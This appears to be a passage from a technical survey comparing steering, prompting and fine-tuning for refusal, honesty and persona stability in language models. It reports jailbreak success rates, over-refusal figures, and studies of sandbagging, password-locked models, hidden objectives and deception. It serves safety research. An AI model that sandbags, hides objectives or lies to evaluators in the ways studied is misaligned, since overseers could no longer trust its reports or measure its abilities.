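Developers can also prompt a model to refuse harmful requests, but the results vary. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that an early Mistral chat model still complied with 55% of harmful requests when given a short safety prompt. Models with extensive safety training could become over-sensitive with such prompts.

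Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the prompt's vectors directly. Their method, DRO, moves the activations of harmful requests along the refusal direction and those of harmless requests the opposite way. A prompt can do this because its effect depends on how each request's tokens attend to it, whereas a fixed steering vector shifts every request the same way at the layer where the developer adds it.

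Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, used a different training goal. Let a be the activation of a request's last token without the safety instruction, and a′ the activation with it. They measure the instruction's influence by

λ = (a·a′) / (a·a)

Training adjusts the instruction to increase λ on harmful requests and keep it near 1 on harmless ones. It minimises

average of −λ² over harmful requests + ρ × average of (1 − λ²)² over harmless requests

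A larger ρ puts more weight on avoiding over-refusal. The formula amplifies the effect of the original instruction and has no term for refusal itself, so it relies on that instruction to tell the model to refuse. λ can also miss changes in the activation. For example, if a is (10, 0) and a′ is (10, 5), λ equals 1, just as it would if the activation had not changed. Dherin and colleagues report that a and a′ stay closely aligned in practice, so this problem should be small.

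The method was tested on Gemma 3 1B, with 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests for training and another 100 for the final test. The hand-written instruction had already lowered attack success from 26.5% to 13.8% but raised over-refusal from 11.6% to 19.6%. With the strongest trained version, attack success was about 10.0% and over-refusal about 15.6%. Ten of the 11 versions that had improved both measures during development also improved both on the test requests. The size of the best improvement is less certain because the strongest version was chosen using its test results. With a low ρ, attack success fell below 2% but over-refusal rose above 50%.

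The learned prompts didn't work equally well on other benchmarks, and training every vector of a longer instruction caused overfitting and increased over-refusal. Dherin and colleagues also say DRO seems to give larger reductions than their method but generalise less well. They left comparisons with steering for later work, so their figures don't show whether a learned prompt can match AlphaSteer or LoRA.

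### Training refusal into the weights

Training a model to reason step by step often weakens its refusals, and a second round of safety training tends to weaken its reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 7 to 14 billion weights on harmful requests paired with plain refusals. Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but worse at mathematics, science and programming. Rank-1 LoRA on the MLPs made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level.

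Higher ranks brought no clear benefit, and updates to the middle layers worked better than updates to early or late ones. A rank-1 update still allows one direction per matrix, so in the largest model, with three MLP matrices in each of 48 layers, it could use 144 directions in total. The changes that full fine-tuning made to most of that model's matrices had a *stable rank* of about 40 to 100. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and it indicates roughly how many directions make up the change.

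Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the result with a linear regression model. The weights start out solving an old task, and the new task uses perpendicular input directions. In the new data, the old task's directions contain only slight noise, and the right output doesn't depend on it. Full fine-tuning therefore eventually sets the old weights to zero, which erases the old skill. LoRA spends its limited rank on the new task first, and only spare rank erases anything. As a share of the loss from forgetting the old task entirely, the damage is at most about

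spare rank / stable rank of the old task's weights

If a rank-1 update is enough for refusal, a rank-8 update has seven more ranks than it needs. Those extra ranks could reduce reasoning by at most about 7% if the stable rank for reasoning is 100, but by up to 70% if it is 10.

LoRA lost its advantage on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without reasoning training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest this is because following instructions has a lower stable rank than reasoning. But if this test used rank 1, their default, there was no extra rank to cause damage, and the theory would predict little loss either way. The model's small size may matter more. They did not test jailbreaks, and their main results leave out over-refusal, which training only on refusals could easily cause.

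Turning a trained defence into a single vector has given mixed results. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains models so that jailbreaks affect their activations less, then extracts a steering direction from the result. Adding this direction to the original GPT-OSS model made it refuse 53% of jailbreaks. However, the responses to harmless requests failed a manual check, and selectivity varied between the two models tested.

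Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three kinds of full fine-tuning on base models, which have been pretrained but not trained as chat assistants. The simplest kind trained the models to imitate good responses to 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. The second added written reasoning before each safety decision. The third used ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The table gives attack success on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts and over-refusal on XSTest.

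| Training (%) | Llama 3.1 8B: attack success | Llama: over-refusal | Gemma 2 9B: attack success | Gemma: over-refusal | Qwen3 8B: attack success | Qwen: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 6.0 | 59.1 | 0.4 | 51.2 | 17.2 |
| Imitation | 47.8 | 59.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 62.4 |
| Imitation with reasoning | 45.3 | 42.8 | 38.6 | 0.8 | 36.6 | 24.0 |
| Preference pairs | 21.8 | 34.4 | 3.4 | 31.6 | 18.8 | 32.0 |

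Like steering, fine-tuning can cause over-refusal. Imitation training made Llama refuse more than half of the harmless questions while barely reducing attack success. Preference training did best against attacks, but this may be partly because it used 11,179 safety prompts, compared with 4,000 for the other two methods. Nguyen and colleagues describe the data as matched despite this difference.

Adding a refusal vector to the trained models lowered attack success on Gemma with reasoning by up to another 18.8 points and left accuracy on knowledge questions stable. On Llama, a steering strength of 10 reduced that accuracy from about 30% to between 0 and 4%. Steering can add to safety training, but a strength that suits one model may make another far less accurate.

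### Refusals that last only a few tokens

In 2024, Qi and others argued that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response. Training adds up a loss of −log p for each token of an example refusal, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If a model without safety training gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.01, the loss on that token is 4.6. Later tokens are easier to predict once the refusal has begun, and a token with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. Training therefore changes the probabilities of the opening tokens most.

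The model also learns only from examples that refuse at once, so it is never trained to stop after it has begun to help. If an attack prevents a refusal at the start of the response, the model may keep helping.

One remedy is to train the model on such recoveries. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a version of fine-tuning that places a short affirmative opening before the refusal, so the model has to learn to refuse even after it has started to agree. Another remedy is to make the model reason about the request before responding. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, reasoning lowered attack success on StrongREJECT from 34.3% under plain imitation to 6.7% for Llama, and from 31.0% to 7.9% for Gemma. The gains on WildJailbreak were much smaller. These tests measure overall resistance to attacks, so they don't show whether the models became better at switching to a refusal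 partway through a response.

Steering throughout generation should help in principle, because the vector raises the probability of refusing at every token, including those after an affirmative opening. A gate that checks each new token could also respond to harm that appears only in the answer, whereas CAST checks only the prompt.

In Zhu and Zhu's tests, brief steering often worked nearly as well as continuous steering, which suggests that a steered refusal may also depend largely on its opening. The attacks in *AlphaSteer* disguise the request but leave the model to write its own opening, so the fixed vector's near-perfect results don't show whether the model would still refuse after beginning to comply. A better test would give steered and fine-tuned models the start of a compliant response and compare how often each still refuses.

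### Restoring refusal after fine-tuning

A chat model can lose some of its refusals when a developer fine-tunes it on harmless medical or legal text, or steers it for another purpose, as when steering towards compliance lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate from 90% to 83% in *Steering Externalities* (2026). Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, restore refusals by editing the weights without further training. Their method, SPECTRA, takes the refusal direction r from the original chat model and uses it to change output matrices in one layer of the fine-tuned model:

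W → W + αrrᵀΠW

Π keeps only the few directions that dominate the matrix's output h = Wx on harmful prompts. The edit therefore has the same effect as

h → h + α(rᵀΠh)r

The strength of the steering depends on the request. If the output on a harmless prompt has little in common with the directions that Π keeps, the model adds almost no steering.

SPECTRA amplifies the refusal signal that remains after fine-tuning, so it can't restore one that has disappeared. In a medical version of Llama 2, Chhabra and colleagues found that the signal had shrunk by about a quarter at the edited layer, almost entirely because that layer now received different inputs from earlier layers. The edit compensates for this loss without correcting the changes in the earlier layers that caused it.

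The original model's direction worked better than the fine-tuned model's. In a version of the edit without Π, it reduced one attack's success rate from 31% to 4%, while the fine-tuned model's direction reduced it to 25%. Chhabra and colleagues found that the original direction distinguished harmful from harmless prompts more sharply at the last prompt token, just before the response begins.

They then applied the full method to five fine-tuned models. The table shows attack success before and after the edit.

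| Model (%) | Optimised suffixes (GCG) | Mutated prompts (GPTFuzz) | Rewritten requests (TAP) | Harmful requests in the model's own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 31 → 6 | 8.8 → 0 | 22 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama 2, law | 66 → 43 | 15 → 13 | 58 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama 2, finance | 62 → 47 | 7.8 → 7.8 | 28 → 0 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
| Gemma 2, medical | 36 → 0 | 68.6 → 7.0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
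| Gemma 2, finance | 66 → 1 | 64.7 → 0 | 8 → 10 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

The improvement was large on Gemma and uneven on Llama, where optimised suffixes still succeeded almost half the time against the law and finance models. Most capability scores changed by less than 4 points, and the largest drop was 5 points, on reading questions for the Gemma finance model. Chhabra and colleagues chose the strength and the size of Π for each model, so a developer can't simply reuse one setting across models.

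With SPECTRA, false refusals on 1,000 everyday instructions changed by −0.8 to +1.3 points. They rose by an average of 94.0 points with a fixed vector, 61.9 with CAST and 7.5 to 20.1 with three other methods that edit or merge weights. This comparison strongly favours SPECTRA, but it doesn't compare the other methods' false refusals with their attack success rates. A weaker setting might have given them a better balance between the two. Everyday instructions are also an easier test than XSTest, because few of them sound dangerous.

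### Comparing results from different papers

Results for CAST vary widely between studies, so a single figure may not be informative. Lee and colleagues measured refusal rates of 2 to 6% on everyday instructions, while Chhabra and colleagues measured increases in refusal rates of 56 to 66 percentage points on similar instructions. Both used the same general method, but on different models, and its behaviour depends on the threshold, the layers and the steering strength.

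Model names can also be misleading. *AlphaSteer* and Nguyen and colleagues both report results for Llama 3.1 8B, but *AlphaSteer* starts from the chat version, while Nguyen and colleagues start from the base version.

The definition of a successful attack varies too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* checks for typical refusal phrases, so a muddled reply without one counts as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues use a classifier that checks for harmful content, so the same reply would probably count as a failed attack. The difference matters especially for steering, because strong steering can produce nonsense.

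*AlphaSteer* offers the most reliable comparison between steering and trained weights, though it does not include a learned prompt and tests refusal fine-tuning on only one model. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adjusts the strength of its steering baselines until they are about as safe as the other methods, which include LoRA training. This design would make such comparisons fairer, because differences in over-refusal mean more when the methods are similarly safe.

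### Models and categories without existing refusals

The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues on base models come close to testing whether training can install refusal in a model that has none. Preference training cut attack success on StrongREJECT from 65.5% to 1.2% on Llama and from 72.1% to 0% on Gemma. But these models already had some tendency to refuse. Before any safety training, the Qwen base model refused 17.2% of the harmless XSTest questions. Kissane and others (2024), cited by Joad and colleagues, found that base models refuse a substantial share of harmful requests and that refusal directions from chat models transfer to them. Steering may therefore also work on a base model, at least one whose pretraining text contained many refusals.

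Gates can also work for categories that aren't harmful. Lee and colleagues' gates also covered legal opinions and health advice, which a model has no general reason to treat as dangerous. A gate only requires the model to represent the topic, and the developer decides how to handle requests about it.

Refusal is hard to install for a category of harmful requests whose activations resemble those of ordinary requests. AlphaSteer cannot make the model refuse a request whose activation h lies in the directions that P removes, because Ph is then zero at any strength λ. SPECTRA has no signal to amplify. A fixed vector can make the model refuse these requests, but it would also make the model refuse similar harmless ones. A learned prefix depends on distinctions that the frozen model can already compute, unless those distinctions emerge in later layers.

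LoRA and full fine-tuning can change the earlier layers so that the category becomes distinguishable. The closest evidence comes from Gröger and colleagues, who taught models to sort made-up words. When the original activations didn't separate the classes, steering vectors did little better than guessing. Rank-64 LoRA did better in these cases but still misclassified almost half of the new words.

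Sometimes the model lacks a fact it needs to recognise a harmful request, such as the name of a newly banned drug. A refusal vector doesn't supply that fact, however strong it is. Fine-tuning could add the name, and so could a written instruction, which has the advantage that the developer can update it the same day.

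## Honesty

An honesty vector can't add facts that the model hasn't learned, just as a refusal vector can't add the name of a newly banned drug. How much steering can help depends on whether the developer wants answers that match the model's beliefs, are correct, or express uncertainty when the model is unsure.

### Belief, accuracy and uncertainty

A model is honest when it says what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. A model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia is honest if it answers "Sydney" and dishonest if it answers "Canberra" to mislead the user. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy, and argues that many earlier honesty benchmarks measured accuracy instead. Larger models gave more accurate answers on MASK but were no more honest.

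An honesty vector can make a model more likely to state an answer that its activations already contain. It can't supply a missing answer, because developers add the same vector whether the question is about Australia or Peru. A developer could store some facts in a vector by training it on them, as Gröger and colleagues did with an arbitrary lookup table, but a vector computed by contrasting honest and dishonest responses contains no such facts.

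Steering can still help a model admit that it doesn't know, because "I don't know" suits every question the model can't answer. But, as with refusal, the developer needs a gate, which here must detect whether the model knows the answer.

Stopping a model from lying doesn't correct its hallucinations, which are unintended falsehoods. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) used questions that Llama 3.1 8B rarely got wrong when asked plainly and almost always got wrong when told to lie. When they set the outputs of 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads to zero, its error rate under the instruction to lie fell to the rate for plain questions. The remaining errors were hallucinations.

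Huan and colleagues also built a steering vector from 200 pairs of prompts that asked for true or false statements. When the model was explicitly told to lie, the vector raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 61.3% to 59.7%. In a simulated sales conversation, they used prompts to give the salesperson different personalities. Adding the vector to these prompts led to more sales at the same level of honesty than using the prompts alone.

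### From inference-time intervention to MASK

Kenneth Li and others introduced *inference-time intervention* in 2023. Herbster and colleagues credit it with establishing the approach of using a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, and then intervening on selected components of the model. Li and others said they aimed to elicit "truthful answers", which is closer to accuracy than to honesty in MASK's sense. In *Representation Tuning* (2024), Ackerman made Llama 2 13B Chat either more or less honest by adding multiples of an honesty vector, then got a similar effect by fine-tuning the vector into the weights.

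Herbster and colleagues extracted their honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The honest and dishonest system prompts differ only in a closing instruction to tell the truth or to deflect. They trained a classifier on the activations from the two kinds of response and took from it both the direction and the threshold that the gates use.

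They compared a fixed vector with their target-value and reflecting gates. The table shows how each would affect three tokens with a threshold of 0, a fixed shift of 3, a target of 3 and the basic reflection strength of 1.

| Token's original value | Fixed vector | Target-value gate | Reflecting gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 2.9 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

The fixed vector also pushes tokens already on the honest side. The target-value gate leaves those tokens alone but gives a large push to tokens barely below the threshold. The reflecting gate corrects each token in proportion to its distance from the threshold.

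The experiments used much higher strengths. For honesty on Llama 3.3 70B, the target was 36 standard deviations above the average for honest responses. This standard deviation was measured across whole-response averages, which vary less than single tokens, but the push is still very strong. The reflecting gate used a strength of 4, which overshot the mirror image.

MASK checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure to lie. All three methods made Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B more honest on it. The table also shows results from Herbster and colleagues' own test of 112 new scenarios, in which another language model rated honesty and coherence from 0 to 100.

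| | No steering | Fixed vector | Target-value gate | Reflecting gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK honesty, Llama (%) | 53.6 | 77.1 | 81.2 | 75.5 |
| MASK honesty, Qwen (%) | 63.2 | 78.8 | 78.4 | 76.0 |
| Honesty in own scenarios, Llama | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| Coherence in own scenarios, Llama | 94 | 89 | 87 | 89 |
| MMLU accuracy, Llama (%) | 82.2 | about 69 | 65.8 | 78.9 |

The gains on MASK were largest for lies about facts the model knew or the prompt provided, and smaller on less familiar scenarios, such as questions about statistics. Coherence fell by only 5 to 7 points, but the fixed vector and the target-value gate considerably reduced Llama's accuracy on MMLU. The reflecting gate preserved most of that accuracy but produced somewhat less honesty. On Qwen, the target-value gate lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one point, so the damage depends on where a model's ordinary activations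 fall relative to the threshold.

Much of the effect seems to come from weakening the instruction to lie. When Herbster and colleagues steered the tokens that Llama generated but not the prompt, honesty in their own scenarios reached 38 to 42, compared with 93 for an honest system prompt without steering. A developer who controls the system prompt would therefore do better to correct it. Steering is more useful when someone else has written the prompt or when the dishonesty has another cause.

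Three further tests covered other sources of dishonesty. In one, models played *Among Us*, a game in which "impostors" win by deceiving the other players. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target-value gate and to 80% with the reflecting gate. The target-value gate also lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of the rise to 95% may reflect worse play by the impostors. Herbster and colleagues attribute the higher win rates to honesty because they say the gates cause no measurable loss of ability, but the MMLU result contradicts this for the target-value gate.

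In AuditBench, an investigating AI agent tries to discover a behaviour that the target model has learned to hide. The agent succeeded in 42 to 44% of cases without steering and in 83 to 91% with these gates. In a model with emergent misalignment from training on risky financial advice, the gates raised MASK honesty from 46.2% to between 74.6% and 79.4%, above the original model's 56.3%. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% but remained between 20.8% and 24.2%, so a model can become more honest and still give harmful advice.

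### Comparisons with fine-tuning and prompting

Herbster and colleagues didn't compare steering with fine-tuning, but Rowan Wang and others did in an evaluation of honesty methods published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in November 2025. They tested a varied set of dishonest models in five settings where models make statements they believe to be false. According to the summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, fine-tuning on general honesty data raised the share of honest responses from 27% to 65%. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that fine-tuning and prompting both did better than steering vectors.

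Herbster and colleagues say steering reduced dishonesty by 15% in that evaluation, compared with 60% in their own test on MASK. By the same measure, fine-tuning reduced dishonesty by about half when it raised honesty from 27% to 65%. Herbster and colleagues attribute the difference between the two steering results to better training data for their vector and a more careful choice of layer. But the tasks also differed, because MASK uses prompts to pressure a model to lie, and Herbster and colleagues had extracted their vector from prompted lies.

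In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (March 2026), Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues tested honesty methods on models that researchers had not made dishonest for the experiment. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Qwen3 models often make false statements about these topics but sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge. The test used 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that good answers might mention.

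The honesty fine-tuning used conversations unrelated to the censored topics. In some, the model answers honestly despite a system prompt that encourages deception. In others, it confesses to deceiving the user in its previous reply. The steering vector came from pairs of examples with the same true reply, one following an instruction to give accurate information and the other following an instruction to give false information.

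Three methods increased truthful answers most reliably:

- fine-tuning on the honesty data
- few-shot prompting, which put 16 truthful answers to other questions before the sensitive one
- having the model continue a plain text instead of replying as a chat assistant

Steering was not among them. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, fine-tuning brought out far more facts than any other method, raising the share revealed from 26% to 73%. Casademunt and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question and counted a fact as revealed if the responses stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. No method eliminated false statements.

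Some of these gains may have little to do with honesty. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also made the models more truthful, though less than fine-tuning on honesty data did, perhaps because any further training weakens the censorship. Few-shot prompting also helped somewhat when the examples were unrelated chat. The reason may not matter to a developer who wants the facts, but a method that merely disrupts censorship may not make the model honest about anything else.

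The steering method was also fairly basic. Casademunt and colleagues used a difference-of-means vector, tried it at two depths, and tuned its strength on ten questions. They didn't test a trained vector or a gate. Layer choice may not be the main problem, since one of the two depths was halfway through the model, where steering worked best on the Qwen model that Herbster and colleagues tested. The problem is more likely that the vector captured the difference between following an honest instruction and following a dishonest one, while the censored models hadn't been instructed to lie.

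Fine-tuning can also teach a model to report its own aims. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model to admit its own mistakes. The method achieved an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.98 at detecting whether a model had a hidden objective, compared with 0 for the original GPT-4.1. The fine-tuned models became more honest when questioned, but they still pursued their hidden objectives.

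These comparisons favour fine-tuning over simple vectors when training has made a model dishonest. They don't show how fine-tuning compares with the gates used on MASK, and they don't test whether any of the methods makes a model better at admitting uncertainty.

### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy is often a failure to say what the model believes. If a user says that whales are fish, a sycophantic model agrees, even though it would classify them correctly when asked a neutral question.

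A vector that simply makes a model disagree more would correct this answer, but it might also make the model contradict a user who says that whales are mammals. The model should disagree only when the user's claim conflicts with its own belief. As in the example of the agent with two bank accounts, no single linear gate on the claim and the belief can detect every mismatch. A better vector would make the model rely more on its own belief, so that it responds correctly to both users without having to detect a mismatch. To find one, a developer would need training examples with both mistaken and correct users.

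In earlier work on sycophancy, neither steering nor fine-tuning was consistently better. Panickssery and colleagues found that steering vectors generalised better than fine-tuning, but Fierro and Roger found that they generalised worse than contrastive weight steering. Sycophancy vectors can also damage other safety behaviour.

Steering and fine-tuning may work best together for honesty. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes Claude models that proposed and tested ways to correct misbehaviour in other models. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Claude also used activation steering instead of the standard prompting, presumably to produce better training answers. Fine-tuning would then make the improvement permanent without further steering.

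### Recovering hidden abilities

A model may deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call *sandbagging*. To study it, they train "password-locked" models that answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password. In an earlier benchmark, fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability but adding a steering vector did not.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered the ability with a different form of steering. Their direction v is the difference between a locked model's mean activations with and without the password. They set each activation's component along v to a constant t\*, its average value when the model answers honestly. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) makes the same edit at every token, using a direction computed from 40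 pairs of activations at the last token of the prompt.

Both papers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the edit closes:

recovery = (edited accuracy − locked accuracy) / (honest accuracy − locked accuracy)

On 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, Le and colleagues recovered 94 to 101% of the gap between the locked score and the score with the password, about as much as fine-tuning. For example, a model that scores 25% when locked, 85% with the password and 82% after the edit has recovered 95% of the gap. They needed no labelled answers, and two to five pairs of activations were enough to find the direction.

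Accuracy depended on the strength of the edit. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the component along v was −28 in the locked model and +68 in the unlocked model. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the component about 61% of the way to the unlocked value, or roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the component to zero covers only 29% of the distance and recovered 26% of the accuracy gap.

Le and colleagues say this is why adding a vector often fails. But a fixed vector that added 96 along v would also move the average locked activation to +68, so weak steering or a poor choice of layers may partly explain the earlier failures. Layer choice had a large effect in these experiments too. Editing five selected layers recovered 22 to 45 percentage points more of the gap than editing five random ones, and editing every candidate layer sometimes did much worse.

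The method also recovered 99% of the gap in a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to answer wrongly whenever it seemed to be under evaluation. It recovered only 44% in a released password-locked version of Gemma 2 9B. It failed on circuit-broken models, in which later layers disrupt the activations again after the edit.

Reference-grafting elicits an ability but doesn't install honesty. At best, it restores the accuracy the model shows when given the password. To find v and t\*, the developer needs examples of the same model answering honestly, which may be hard to get if the model hides its abilities and the developer knows no password that unlocks them.

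The directions don't work as a general honesty setting either. Within password-locked models, a direction found on school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge in other subjects. But prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each produced a different direction, and the prompted and fine-tuned directions were nearly perpendicular and did not transfer. This may help explain why a vector taken from prompted lies had little effect on the censored Qwen models. Yet Herbster and colleagues' vector, which also came from prompted lies, roughly doubled the discovery of trained-in behaviours on AuditBench, so some directions do carry over from one source of dishonesty to another.

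### What an honesty direction represents

A direction that separates honest from dishonest activations may represent something other than honesty. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two LoRA versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. A linear classifier distinguished the activations of the two versions almost perfectly.

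As a control, Zolfaghari trained two more versions on random data that did not differ in honesty. A classifier could also tell these apart almost perfectly, so LoRA training leaves a detectable trace whatever the data. The honesty direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction of this trace, which suggests the honesty direction also contained something specific to the wrong answers. But the classifier did little better than chance on reworded questions. This is hard to reconcile with its high accuracy on a separate set of exam questions, which presumably differed more from the training questions than the rewordings did.

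Steering along the direction had no reliable effect on how often the models gave wrong answers. The changes were small, didn't increase steadily with steering strength, and often came with repetitive or meaningless text. This is only weak evidence that the direction has no causal role, because Zolfaghari mostly steered in the first three layers, with vectors one or two times as long as the average activation. Still, the result matches AxBench, where directions that detected a concept well often steered poorly.

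The post *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* gives another reason to use such controls. It describes training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning and, as a control, on true reasoning. The two kinds of training usually had almost the same effects on later behaviour. Without the control, a researcher might have attributed those effects to dishonesty.

Directions taken from role-play can have a similar problem. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) contrasted activations from deceptive and honest characters, then tested the resulting directions on replies that all read "I do not know the answer." Some replies were true, and others were lies by a model that did know. On Llama 3.3 70B, the role-play directions had mainly captured the wording of a denial, and they distinguished the lies no better than the best random directions.

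Al Zami and colleagues got better results by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They followed each question with the same scripted denial. The resulting "knowledge direction" separated true from false denials on Llama and Mistral, narrowly on Qwen, and not on Gemma. A gate for admitting uncertainty would need a signal like this, but steering along the knowledge direction has so far given only suggestive results.

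In a small steering test, adding a role-play direction reduced how often Llama disclosed a hidden fact from 48% to 20%, while random directions had no such effect. The steered answers also sounded like the deceptive characters. Subtracting such a direction might therefore change how the model speaks without making it more honest in other situations.

Models made deliberately dishonest are also difficult to use as tests, because a model that has learned to say something false may have come to believe it. In their post *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving argue that many existing test models haven't been shown to believe the opposite of what they say. They report that most of the seven model families showed only limited evidence of holding the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If a model believes a falsehood, a perfect honesty method will leave its answer unchanged, and an evaluation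 that assumes the model is lying will count this as a failure. The censored Qwen models are a better test in this respect, because they sometimes give the correct answer without any intervention.

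## Keeping a stable persona

A model's *persona* is the character it presents, including its tone, its apparent values and how it describes itself. A persona is stable if the model keeps it through long conversations, when a user is in emotional distress, and after being asked to play someone else. This is much harder than showing a trait once. For example, a tutoring model that is patient in its first reply but contemptuous in its fortieth doesn't have a stable persona.

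Personas set only by a prompt often fail this standard. *Persistent Personas* (2025) reports that they faded over long dialogues, especially when the user had a task to finish. The models' scores on a personality questionnaire also moved back towards their scores without a persona. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the models' descriptions of themselves stayed the same, but strong and moderate traits became less visible in their conversation. The questionnaire results differed between the studies, but the behaviour faded in both, so a test of stability has to look at what a model writes late in a conversation.

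### Finding the Assistant Axis

Developers train most chat models to play one default character, a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in activation space that measures how close a model is to this character.

They told Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as a reviewer, a bard or a ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and the models answered the same 240 questions under each one. Another language model judged whether each response fully adopted the role. Averaging the activations over the tokens of those responses gave a vector for the role. Lu and colleagues also recorded the models answering the same questions as themselves. At each layer, the Assistant Axis is a difference of means:

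v = mean default activation − mean of the vectors for fully adopted roles

They got the idea for this definition earlier, when they looked for the direction along which the role vectors varied most and found assistant-like roles at one end. At the middle layer, that direction's cosine similarity with v was above 0.71 in all three models. Resemblance to the assistant is therefore roughly the main way characters differ inside these models.

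The axis also affects models that have had no chat training. Lu and colleagues added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions described supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, more often and religious callings less often. Chat training seems to have built the assistant largely from kinds of people the models could already imitate.

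### Measuring drift

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over each response and took the dot product with v. A lower value means the model is further from its default persona. They simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another language model playing the user. The models mostly stayed close to this persona when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

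A model's position on the axis depended mainly on the latest message, so the word "drift" can mislead by suggesting a slow slide. The content of that message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the response had moved from the previous one. In one example, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of inside information. Ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought it back to the assistant's range, and it then refused half the time when asked about getting a fake passport.

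A model's distance from the assistant persona can warn of harmful behaviour, but it doesn't measure how harmful the model will be. The further the first turn moved a model from the assistant end of the axis, the more harmful questions the model tended to answer in the second turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude. However, the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

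### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues use the axis to hold the persona in place. Their method, *activation capping*, sets a minimum τ for the activation's component along v, where v has length one:

h → h + v·max(τ − h·v, 0)

Suppose τ is 10. If h·v is 6, the model adds 4v, which raises h·v to 10. If h·v is 14, the model adds nothing. The table compares this with always adding 4v and with a linear adapter chosen to make the same changes at 6 and 14.

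| Original component | Fixed vector | Linear adapter | Capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 13 | 11.5 | 10 |
| 14 | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| 18 | 22 | 16 | 18 |

The fixed vector pushes an already assistant-like activation even further, and the linear adapter pulls the highest activation down. Capping raises low values and leaves all high ones unchanged. Only a nonlinear function can do this, so a developer can't fold capping into a bias or a weight matrix. Capping is the same operation as the target-value gate that Herbster and colleagues used for honesty, with the target equal to the threshold. The name "capping" is slightly misleading because the method sets a lower limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls this operation a "floor" and keeps "cap" for an upper limit.

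Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that every later block adds its own output to the residual stream and can push the component below the limit again. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

They chose τ from responses they had already collected, both role-play and ordinary answers. Of the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the component along v, the 25th gave the best balance between reducing harmful replies and preserving ability. It was also close to the average for ordinary assistant responses. The percentiles may be counted from the assistant's end of v, since the 25th percentile counted from the role-playing end would be unlikely to fall so near that average. Because the limit is near the assistant's average, capping must also adjust many ordinary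 responses, though usually by small amounts.

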